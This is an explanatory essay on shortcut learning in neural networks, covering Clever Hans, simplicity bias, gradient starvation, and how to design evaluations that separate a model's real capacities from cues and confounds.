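# Shortcut learning and confounds as explanations of neural networks' apparent capacities

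## What a shortcut is and why a test score leaves the capacity open

Shortcut learning happens when a trained system gets right answers by a rule other than the one its makers intended. The term comes from research on neural networks, which are computer programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A network gets its rule from an automatic procedure called training, rather than from a programmer. Training runs the network on many examples, compares its outputs with the correct ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The resulting rule only has to give the right outputs on those examples, and usually many different rules would do so.

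People who test networks mostly want to know whether a network has a capacity, meaning an ability, such as reading beliefs or drawing analogies, that should show across many tasks and not just on one test. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails where the intended rule would still work. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses this one term for a range of failures that different fields had described separately. In one of its examples, a network labels photographs of cows correctly when the cows stand on grass but fails when a cow stands on a beach. The grass is a cue, meaning a feature of the input that predicts the answer but isn't what the test is about.

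The best-documented early case concerns a horse.

### Clever Hans

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, gave free daily exhibitions of a horse named Hans in a Berlin courtyard. He had spent four years teaching Hans with wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of numbers. Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot. When asked for two fifths plus a half, he tapped nine and then ten. He gave the factors of 28, spelled words using a numbered letter table, named the weekday of a date and picked out the note that spoiled a chord. He also answered strangers while von Osten was away, which weighed against the obvious suspicion of fraud. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager who knew the tricks of animal training, reported that it had found no trickery and no familiar signal.

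The psychologist Carl Stumpf then organised a proper investigation, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes two decisive controls. In the first, nobody present knew the answer. When the experimenters held up a numeral that only the horse could see, Hans was right in 8% of 49 trials; when the questioner knew the numeral, he was right in 98% of 42. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 on the same problems once the men knew the sums. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, so tiredness or unwillingness in the horse could not explain the failures.

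The second control used large blinders to block the horse's view of the questioner. When the questioner was certainly out of sight, Hans gave 2 right answers in 35 trials. When the questioner stepped forward into view, 89% of 56 answers were right. Hans wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort from them does not explain the difference.

Both controls could let cues through. In one series of 14 calendar questions that the questioner could not answer, Hans still got four right, but it turned out that his keeper was standing by and knew those four dates. An earlier, smaller pair of blinders left Pfungst unsure in 39 of 108 trials whether Hans had peeked, and Hans was right in 72% of those 39. Von Osten counted such trials as ones in which the horse could not see. Counted that way, Hans would have scored a little over half without seeing anybody, and it would have been natural to conclude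 that he did not need to see anyone to answer correctly.

Pfungst eventually spotted the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, the questioner unknowingly jerked his head up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst reports that a questioner could turn his back on Hans and still get the right answer, because the signal was the movement of the head. Modern retellings often put the cue in the face instead. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a NeurIPS 2025 talk, says the horse read facial expressions.

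Pfungst then checked the explanation by producing the cue on purpose. He asked for 13 but stayed bent over until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and held still for 14 taps, Hans tapped 14. Admirers had noticed that Hans tapped faster when the answer was a large number, and thought this showed that the horse knew he had many taps to make. Pfungst found that the speed depended on how far the questioner leaned. Finally, he took the horse's place, tapping with his hand while 25 people in turn concentrated on a number. All but two made the same kind of involuntary movement, seldom as large as a millimetre, and none of them knew what he was looking for.

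So Hans couldn't do arithmetic, but he was remarkable in other ways: he saw smaller movements than most people can see, kept his attention on them for long stretches, and had learned to respond to a few of them with movements of his own. Pfungst held that the case gave no proof of conceptual thought in animals, but he also refused to conclude that animals are machines.

In an ordinary exhibition, the questioner nearly always knew the answer. This was a confound, a property of the test that varies together with the thing being tested, so that either could explain the result. "Hans can add" and "Hans stops tapping when someone's head goes up" predicted the same taps. The second is a rival explanation, an account of the success that does not require the claimed capacity. Watching more of these exhibitions, however closely, would not have favoured one explanation over the other.

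Geirhos and colleagues add a story about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and when the experimenters controlled for odour, the apparent colour discrimination disappeared. The story comes from a personal communication about events decades earlier, so it is much weaker evidence than Pfungst's records, but it has the same structure, in that colour and smell varied together.

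### Competence and performance

In psychology and linguistics, the standard terms for what Hans did and what people inferred from it are performance and competence. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced them in 1965, and *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) restates them without presupposing a human mind. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's underlying ability to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A test score measures performance on a particular occasion and under particular constraints.

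Performance can overstate or understate competence. A student can do well by cheating without knowing the material, or know it and do badly because of panic. The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) similarly cautions that passing one test does not establish that a current system has a capacity, nor does failing one establish that the capacity is missing.

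We can often safely infer a person's competence from a test score, because examiners know a lot about how people work. A child who gets 98% on a page of sums has very probably added the numbers, because the other ways of getting 98% are hard for a child. Millière and Rathkopf point out that experiments on humans rely on background assumptions of this sort, and that there is no prior reason to expect them to hold for language models. Good answers to moral dilemmas, for example, do not show that a model has the understanding that would normally underlie such answers in a person, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues, drawing on work by Haas and colleagues.

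### Four classes of decision rule

To catch networks that merely memorise their training examples, researchers routinely split their data at random before training into a training set, which they use to adjust the weights, and a test set, which they hold back. A network that has only memorised will do badly on the test set. Because the split is random, both sets come from the same source in the same proportions, which makes the test in-distribution. Test data that differ systematically from the training data are out-of-distribution.

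Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by how far they get through these checks. In their worked example, a network has to tell whether each picture in a small set shows a star or a moon.

| Class of rule | Training set | In-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test | Example with stars and moons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | fails | fails | fails | answer "star" if any pixel is white |
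| Overfitting solution | works | fails | fails | memorise each training picture |
| Shortcut | works | works | fails | go by position, or count white pixels |
| Intended solution | works | works | works | go by shape |

In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were smaller and always at the top left or bottom right. So three rules solved the training set: one based on shape, one on size (counting white pixels) and one on location. All three also solved the ordinary test set, where the same regularities held. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple three-layer network on these pictures, and it did very well on new pictures of the same kind. When they changed where the objects appeared, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the location rule.

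Each out-of-distribution test defeats only the rules that depend on the features it changes. Randomising the size of the objects would defeat the rule that counts white pixels, but if the stars stayed in their usual corners, a network that used location would still get everything right. Nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the correct basis for the answer; the experimenters brought that preference, which people find obvious.

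An ordinary test misses a shortcut because the random split leaves the cue about as reliable in the test set as in the training set. If a cue matches the correct label in 95% of all items, a rule that uses only the cue will be right on about 95% of the items in each set. Collecting more test data does not help, because it only brings the score closer to 95%. Chance typically moves the score by about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 items and by less than 0.1 with 100,000.

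A second network has the intended capacity but errs at random on 5% of items, regardless of the cue. It also scores 95%, so on 1,000 items each network gets about 950 right. They differ on the 50 items where the cue points to the wrong label: the first network gets all of these wrong, and the second gets 47 or 48 right. The overall score hides this difference because it combines those 50 items with the other 950. In the stars-and-moons pictures, location always matched the label, so the ordinary test contained no items where the two disagreed.

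### A hundred networks with the same score

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) tested whether real networks, unlike toy examples, have mostly learned the same thing when their scores are equal. It used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. A language model is a network that has learned from a large body of text to predict words. Developers commonly adapt such a model to a particular job by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of labelled examples.

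McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same dataset to decide whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs all started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT that gave the answer.

On the standard test, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and they made largely the same mistakes. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the 9,815 items, and there were 526 that every run got wrong.

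McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on HANS, a test set that targets rules based on matching words. One type of item swaps subject and object. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". A network that answers "implied" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first will get all such items wrong. Accuracy on them ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% across the runs, with a mean of 19%, where guessing would give 50%. On another type of item, which adds a prepositional phrase, accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%.

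Judging by these figures, the runs probably relied on word overlap to very different degrees, rather than dividing into some that understood syntax and some that did not. On sentences with swapped subjects and objects, even the best run was only modestly better than chance, and on passive sentences no run got above 4%. A general reluctance to answer "implied" hardly explains the better runs, since every run was at least 93% right on the matching items where word overlap gives the correct answer. Later work supports the view that the difference between runs is not just noise in the scores. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that the more and less successful runs had settled in separate regions of low training error, with higher error in between.

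BERT is very old by the standards of late 2026, so it matters whether the result carries over. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found something similar in 270 small Transformers (the type of network behind most current language models). They trained these to judge strings of parentheses, using data on which two rules always agree. Under one rule, a string must have equally many opening and closing parentheses; under the other, it must be properly nested. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy in-distribution. On strings like ")(", which are balanced in number but not nested, some networks followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A third, smaller group went by the first symbol alone. That rule would get only about 75% of the ordinary test items right, so those networks cannot have been relying on it there. A good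 in-distribution score therefore does not show which rule a network uses, or guarantee that it will use the same rule when the data change.

The evidence is thinner for larger models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared language models that differed in their random starting conditions. The larger ones converged again late in training, while the smaller ones never did. This suggests that the variation may shrink with size. But the study measured how much models agreed when predicting words of text, which is closer to the standard test, where the BERT runs already agreed, than to HANS. Different internals also don't necessarily mean different rules. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), copies of a very small language model, Pythia-14M, followed much the same course in learning to resolve ambiguous words,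 but their key components were in different layers. None of these studies repeats the 100-run experiment on a frontier model of 2026.

Some more recent evidence shows that much stronger systems can also give right answers without the intended rule. In a talk, Mitchell describes an experiment that gave puzzles to OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The experimenters also asked the models to state the rule. When a model's grid was correct, its stated rule was the intended one only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In the remaining cases, the rule either did not fit the examples or fitted them without capturing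 the intended concept. A stated rule need not be the one that produced the grid, so the 30% is at best a rough estimate of how often the models reached a correct grid without the intended rule. The talk reports no results for the models of 2026.

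## Why training favours shortcuts

A shortcut requires a cue in the data and a learner that uses it. Geirhos and colleagues treat the two separately, which is useful because they call for different remedies. Whoever collects the data can sometimes remove a cue, but a preference for a certain kind of cue comes from the network and the training procedure, so it will probably reappear with the next dataset.

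### Where the cues come from

Many cues reflect real patterns in the world. Cows mostly stand on grass, and collecting photographs that show this is not a mistake. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, contains many other such cues. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) report in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that most of ImageNet's butterfly pictures include flowers, and most of its pictures of a tench (a fish) show someone holding it.

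Builders of language datasets often pay people to write many short items, and the writers' habits add cues to the data. For example, an easy way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, and in MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, words such as "no" and "never" are correlated with the label "contradiction".

Other cues come from how researchers collect the data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan. This let it predict pneumonia fairly well because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.

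Computer-generated datasets can also contain shortcuts. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, a 2026 paper on logic problems, reports that features as shallow as token counts correlated with whether a conclusion was provable. Rebalancing the dataset weakened those correlations, but more complicated ones may have remained.

### A worked example with two features

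A model simple enough to work out by hand shows how a learner comes to rely more on a cue than on the intended feature. Suppose every item has a label of +1 or −1 and two features. The intended feature always has the same sign as the label, so a rule based on it alone would never be wrong, but its size is only 0.2. The cue has size 1, and its sign matches the label's in 95% of items.

The model is logistic regression. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Let m be the label times the score, so that m is positive when the answer is right, and larger when the model is more confident. Training reduces the average of log(1 + e^(−m)) by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that lowers this error. The direction and steepness of the change are the gradient. For this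 model, each item pushes each weight by

label × feature × 1/(1 + e^m),

and one step adds the average push times a learning rate, here 1.

The weights start at zero, so m is 0 for every item and the last factor is 0.5. Every item pushes the intended feature's weight up by 0.5 × 0.2, so that weight becomes 0.10. For the cue, 95% of items push the weight up by 0.5 and 5% push it down by 0.5, so it becomes 0.45. The score multiplies the weights by the features again, so the intended feature's small size reduces its contribution twice. It contributes 0.02 to the score, and the cue contributes 0.45.

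After this single step, the model is right on 95% of ordinary items. It is wrong on every conflict item (a test item where the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers), because the cue outweighs the intended feature by 0.45 to 0.02.

Each further training step helps less, because the factor 1/(1 + e^m) shrinks as the model becomes more confident of a right answer. Items the model already gets right using the cue therefore contribute less and less to the updates. The table continues the calculation.

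| Steps taken | Weight of intended feature | Weight of cue | m when the cue is right | m on a conflict item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.47 | −0.43 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.82 | −0.75 |
| about 60 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.0 | −2.3 |
| about 600 | 9 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0 |

After about 60 steps, the factor has dropped to 0.05 for the 95% of items where the cue is right. Each step now adds only about 0.018 to the intended feature's weight, compared with 0.10 at the start. Each conflict item still has a large effect, with a factor of 0.91, but there are few of them. The model starts to get them right only after roughly 600 steps. Accuracy on an ordinary test set would reach 95% after the first step and stay there for hundreds of steps, so someone watching it might reasonably stop training.

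With unlimited training, though, this model would drop the cue. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) cites proofs that linear networks, given data that a linear rule can classify perfectly, approach the maximum-margin solution, which leaves the most room between the decision boundary and the nearest items. Here, that solution is given by the smallest weights for which m is at least 1 on every item. If a is the intended feature's weight and b the cue's, then 0.2a + b and 0.2a − b must both be at least 1, and the smallest such weights are a = 5 and b = 0. In the run, the cue's weight levels off near 1.5 while the intended feature's weight keeps growing, so the cue matters less and less.

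This improvement depends on the conflict items in the training data. If the cue matched the label in every training item, the maximum-margin weights would be about 0.19 and 0.96, and the model would get conflict items wrong no matter how long it trained.

### Simplicity bias

In the example, training favours the cue because it is larger. Training can also favour a cue because it is simpler, and Shah and colleagues built datasets to test this. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify by that feature alone. In one dataset, every feature predicted the label perfectly, but only one separated the two classes with a single threshold. On each of the other features, the classes lay in five alternating bands.

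To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of some features across the test items, which broke any link between those features and the label. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple feature but did not change when they shuffled all the complex ones, even with 249 complex features and only one simple one. The same kinds of network could learn the complex features, and reached 100% accuracy when Shah and colleagues removed the simple one.

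They found the same thing with pictures. Each image had a handwritten digit on top and a photograph below, with zeros always above cars and ones always above trucks. Four standard image networks of the time, including ResNet50 and DenseNet121, relied entirely on the digit. Yet one of the four, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

The preference persisted even when it reduced accuracy. Shah and colleagues added noise to a simple feature so that it could predict the correct label at most 95% of the time, and combined it with complex features that always predicted it. The networks still used the simple feature and scored about 95% on new items. They classified at least 98% of the training items correctly, so they had presumably memorised many of the noisy items instead of learning the complex features. A search over four training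 settings did not help. The networks did worse than the linear model above, which eventually stops relying on a cue that is 95% accurate.

These datasets are artificial, and the extreme result may not hold elsewhere. Simplicity bias is also a large part of the usual explanation of why networks generalise at all, because many simple rules are true and a network that preferred complicated ones would overfit more. According to *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), the bias depends on design choices, especially the activation function, which is the nonlinear operation that each unit applies to its input.

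*Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, raises the possibility that networks prefer patterns because they occur unusually often, not because they are simple. Simple patterns may just happen to be frequent in nature or in the data people collect. Frequency alone can't explain the results on Shah's datasets, where the complex features were also present in every item, but it could still explain a good deal of what happens with natural data.

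### Gradient starvation

The shrinking push in the worked example is called gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which described frequent features starving less frequent ones of gradient. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, defined it more generally, saying that one feature starves another if making the first stronger lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens with two interacting features of unequal strength, under simplifying assumptions that make the network behave almost linearly.

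In the paper's main experiment, a network had to classify pictures of handwritten digits as 0–4 or 5–9. The experimenters coloured the digits so that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one part of the training data and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test data. They also made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a network that judged perfectly by shape would score 75%. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 91.1% on the training data and 23.7% on the test data. One trained on grey digits scored 73.0% on the test data, so the task could be learned from shape.

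Pezeshki and colleagues then added a penalty on large output scores, which keeps the network from becoming so confident that items stop contributing to the gradient. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%. The network had still learned the colours, because it scored 9.4% on images with the digit removed and the colours reversed, the same as the ordinary network. But it was less confident about colour, so the shape could outweigh it. The researchers chose their settings using the test data, so this is better evidence about the mechanism than about how well the penalty would work in practice.

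The proof by Pezeshki and colleagues covers nearly linear networks, and a more recent one drops that restriction. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a two-layer network meant to learn whether two particular inputs differ, a rule that no straight boundary can express. A third input, the cue, usually matched the label. They proved that the network learns the cue first and exponentially fast, and that the cue then suppresses the intended feature.

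Their full result assumes that conflict items become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. In that case, accuracy tends to 100% on items where the cue is right and to 0% on conflict items, even with roughly enough data to learn the intended rule if the cue were absent. The network can do better when conflict items keep a fixed share of the data. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough share of conflict items, some units began to learn the intended rule around step 500, though the network also kept the cue.

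### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "availability" for properties that make a feature easier to use, such as size and simplicity. It contrasts availability with predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data. In the worked example, the intended feature's predictivity is 100% and the cue's is 95%, but the cue is far more available.

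Even a statistically optimal classifier would give some weight to a cue that carries extra information, so a network that uses one is not necessarily making a mistake. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a network relied on the cue than the optimal classifier did. They generated data with an intended feature that was right 90% of the time and varied the cue. When the cue was right 85% of the time but had 64 times the amplitude of the intended feature, the networks relied on it too much, and deeper networks did so more.

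Linear models showed little of this bias, but adding a single layer of nonlinear units produced it. Hermann and colleagues also derived the difference mathematically, using an approximation for very wide two-layer networks. This result fits the worked example, where a linear model favours the larger feature early in training but not by the end.

A feature's availability can depend simply on how many pixels it covers. When a ResNet-18 network was trained on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label, it relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour was somewhat less reliable. The same network was also trained on Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. Making the birds larger, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour all improved its accuracy on birds in the wrong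 surroundings.

A shortcut's availability is harder to separate from its correlation with the label when measured in a trained network. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied this correlation and found that the measured availability rose with it. The paper also found that the measure can miss a second shortcut that the network learns later.

### The amount of training data

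Adding examples from the same source can change whether a network uses a cue, even though the cue remains in the data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. A description includes a fixed number of bits to state the rule, plus bits for each example to correct whatever the rule fails to predict. Suppose the intended rule takes 1,000 more bits to state than the cue but needs 0.2 fewer bits per example. The cue then gives the shorter description until there are 5,000 examples, after which the intended rule does.

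Marty and colleagues tested this on digit images that contained a colour cue and small watermarks. As the training set grew, networks switched from colour to shape at about the predicted size. In a second set-up, the watermarks were more predictive than shape but hard to learn, because each training source had its own set. The networks used shape at intermediate training-set sizes and switched to the watermarks with more data. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

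Enlarging a training set can stop a network from relying on a simple shortcut, but enlarging it further can lead the network to rely on a complicated one. The second effect seems more relevant to systems trained on enormous amounts of data, although the experiment used small images and features that the researchers had designed to be separable.

### Transformers and language models

Much of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers and very small networks. Transformers also prefer simple rules, and in *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) show one way this preference can cause errors. They trained transformers to compute functions of strings of zeros and ones, after randomly flipping some of the input bits. On many randomly chosen functions, the transformers reached nearly the best possible accuracy on new noisy strings but had learned the wrong function, so they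 made errors on strings without noise.

Their explanation is that noise often makes a simpler function predict as well as the true one, or better, and transformers then learn the simpler function because of their bias towards simplicity. Transformers didn't always fail, though. When the target was whether most of a certain odd-sized set of bits were ones, they learned it from noisy data much more reliably than LSTMs, an older type of network with less of a simplicity bias.

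Language models do seem to learn the simplest patterns first. *Position* cites 2025 work by Chang and Bergen, who found that models develop a component for predicting a word from the one before it early in training, and by Michaelov and colleagues, who found that very early predictions follow the overall frequency of words. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) connects this to starvation: once a model can predict a passage from a familiar phrase, the error falls, whether or not the model has learned anything deeper about the passage. These findings concern the order of learning and don't show that a finished model relies on shortcuts, since a model that learns word pairs first may well learn grammar and arithmetic later.

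Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted an irrelevant pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples used to fine-tune Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. In one set-up, right answers contained a date and wrong ones did not. Across 162 trained models, accuracy was often lower at 90% than at 10%, but on some mathematics tasks it was about the same or slightly higher.

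Training models to imitate correct answers worked better for questions about a document, while training them on pairs of better and worse answers worked better for mathematics. Larger models may have been more robust, but Shuieh and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. They tested only Llama 3 models, which are well behind the frontier of late 2026. These models also had many abilities from pretraining before anyone planted a cue, so the results provide little evidence about which rules they learned in pretraining.

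### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network which relies on a cue has often learned the intended feature too. They trained a ResNet-50 network on Waterbirds, where 95% of the birds appeared in their usual surroundings. On the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, it was right 73.8% of the time. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network's worst result was 93.7%, compared with 95.5% for a network trained only on grey backgrounds. Another network, trained only on birds in their usual surroundings, scored 38.4% on the worst combination but reached 94% on grey.

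The last layer of such a network is a linear classifier, which combines the features that the earlier layers compute. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced it with a new one trained on a smaller dataset in which every combination was equally common, without changing the rest of the network. Retraining only the last layer should have achieved little if the earlier layers had not encoded the intended feature.

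| Task and network | Cue | Worst group before | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (ResNet-50) | background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Hair colour in CelebA photographs (ResNet-50) | gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI sentence pairs (BERT) | negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |

Pretraining explains part of this result. The ResNet-50 had already learned from ImageNet, which includes many birds, so it could have had good bird features before it saw Waterbirds. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of training images, a new linear classifier on their features could recover the lower picture's class almost as well as a network trained only on the lower pictures.

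With a perfect match, the result depended on how hard the lower picture was. Its class could still be recovered when it was another digit or an item of clothing, even though the original networks got every image in their worst group wrong. When it was a photograph of a car or truck, the class could not be recovered with comparable accuracy. Extreme simplicity bias can therefore keep a network from learning a feature properly, but this seems to require both a perfect cue and a large difference in difficulty.

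Retraining the last layer doesn't fully remove shortcuts either. It only partly shifted an ImageNet network from judging by texture to judging by shape. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) traced shortcuts through several vision models and found that no single layer accounted for them. Earlier layers tended to encode the shortcut cue, while later ones tended to lose the intended feature, so some information about that feature may be gone by the last layer.

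Language models can similarly have the relevant facts and not use them. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) asked language models which of two entities had the larger value of some numerical property, and also extracted each model's own estimates of the two values. For the smallest models, those estimates predicted the choice less well than a simple formula based on which entity was more popular, which was more associated with words for size, and which came first in the question. For larger models, the estimates predicted the choice better, though the formula remained competitive.

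## Stating the claim and the explanations that compete with it

The claim "this language model can draw analogies" is too vague to test, because a supporter can treat a high score as proof and blame a low one on unfair questions. Before running a test, an evaluator should write down which tasks the capacity should help with, which changes to those tasks should make no difference, and which errors would count against the claim.

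Researchers have already done some of this work on analogies. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell discusses a 2023 paper reporting that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, beat people on three sets of analogy problems and came close on a fourth. In one set, the solver learns that the string abc changes to abd and must make the analogous change to pqrs. A solver who recognizes that the last letter has moved one place along the alphabet should also be able to solve the problem when it gives a different alphabet, with some letters in new positions or symbols such as % in place of letters. An answer that still follows the ordinary alphabet would be evidence against the claim, while a slip in copying a long string would be much weaker evidence.

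When Mitchell and Martha Lewis ran this test, people did about as well with the new alphabets as with the old one, while GPT-3 and some later GPT models did substantially worse. The talk includes no results on these puzzles for the models of late 2026.

Errors can be informative even when the overall score is high. Mitchell cites a finding that GPT-4 made more mistakes when the correct output was an unusual string than when it was a common one, even though the tasks were equivalent. A general ability to do the task shouldn't depend on how common the answer is.

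Mitchell takes six principles from research on animals and babies. They are to try new variations, analyse errors, be curious about mechanisms, distinguish competence from performance, watch for one's own habit of seeing human traits everywhere (a monkey that seems to smile is terrified), and run control experiments for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour. Mitchell thinks the last is perhaps the most important, and that AI researchers largely ignore it.

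### Five rivals to write down

A control experiment has to control for something in particular, so the evaluator needs a list of rival explanations. For a multiple-choice version of the letter puzzles, it might look like this:

- A cue in part of the input: the right option is usually the only one in alphabetical order, so the model can pick it without looking at the example.
- A memorised item: the puzzle and its answer were on a web page in the training data, which is a case of contamination.
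- A memorised template: the model has met many puzzles like this one and has learned to replace the last letter with the next letter of the alphabet.
- A bias towards one answer: the model tends to choose option B, and B happens to be right more often than the other options.
- A more general mechanism: the model is good at continuing any regular sequence, and that is enough for these puzzles.

The table gives the accuracy that each explanation predicts under different manipulations. "Either" means that the explanation leaves the result open.

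| Items given to the model | Capacity | Cue | Memorised item | Memorised template | Answer bias | General mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary items | high | high | high | high | high | high |
| Example (abc to abd) deleted | low | high | either | high | high | low |
| New items of the same form | high | high | low | high | high | high |
| Same puzzles, made-up alphabet | high | either | low | low | high | high |
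| Right answer equally often in each position | high | high | either | high | low | high |
| Cue points to a wrong option | high | below chance | either | high | high | high |
| Sequences to continue, with no analogy to draw | either | either | either | either | either | high |

A manipulation can distinguish the capacity from a rival explanation only if the two predict different results, so the ordinary items in the first row can't distinguish any of them. Writing new items, a common response to worries about contamination, rules out memorised items but none of the other four rivals. In the last row, only a low score is useful, because a model that solves the analogies but can't continue a sequence is not relying on a general skill at sequences. A model that does both could be relying on that skill.

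The entries are idealised, because a real model may use a cue on some items and the intended rule on others. Its scores would then fall between "high" and "low", and the evaluator would have to work out how much of its success each explanation accounts for.

### How much one item can tell

Suppose a model with the capacity would pass 90% of ordinary items, and a model using a shortcut would pass 85%. The likelihood ratio for a pass is its probability under the capacity explanation divided by its probability under the shortcut explanation, which is 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. A pass therefore raises the evaluator's odds for the capacity over the shortcut by about 6%, whatever they were beforehand. If the model with the capacity would pass a conflict item 85% of the time and the model using the shortcut only 10%, a pass on that item multiplies the odds by 8.5.

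A failure favours the shortcut by a factor of 0.15/0.10, or 1.5, on an ordinary item and 0.90/0.15, or 6, on a conflict item. If a model passes 90 of 100 ordinary items, the passes multiply the odds for the capacity by about 171 and the failures divide them by about 58, so the whole test favours the capacity by a factor of about 3. Two passes on conflict items favour the capacity by a factor of about 72.

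The result from the ordinary items also depends heavily on guessing the percentages correctly. If the shortcut would actually pass 88% of them, the factor of 3 drops to 1.2. But if the shortcut would pass 20% of the conflict items instead of 10%, two passes still favour the capacity by a factor of 18.

Multiplying the ratios like this assumes that the items are independent, and they often aren't. Ten passes on independent conflict items would favour the capacity by a factor of nearly two billion. But if the ten items are one puzzle with the letters changed, a model that passes the first will probably pass the rest, whether or not it has the capacity. The ten passes together may then provide little more evidence than one.

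A likelihood ratio also compares only the explanations that someone has thought of. Suppose the conflict items have been online for a year, and a model that had memorised them would pass 95%. Each pass then favours the capacity over the original shortcut by a factor of 8.5, but slightly favours memorisation over the capacity, by a factor of 0.95/0.85. No list of rivals is complete, so a result that counts strongly against one may not count against the others.

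### Construct validity

Even a test with good controls can measure something narrower than its name suggests. Psychologists call an attribute such as reasoning ability a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of construct validity.

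Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a web of expected relations to other constructs and to observable things. A test is valid if its scores show those relations. Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, instead asked whether the evidence justifies the conclusions people draw from a score and how they use it. Denny Borsboom's 2004 account is the most demanding because it requires that the attribute exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores.

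Freiesleben prefers the first and shows how it would work for reasoning. The evaluator starts with a network, such as the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory in the middle, and a general factor at the top. Each narrow task, such as continuing a number sequence, gets its own benchmark. The evaluator checks that the benchmark's items represent the task and are not in the models' training data. The evaluator also checks that two separately built benchmarks for the same task agree, and that the scores predict practical results, such as how well a model fills in tax forms.

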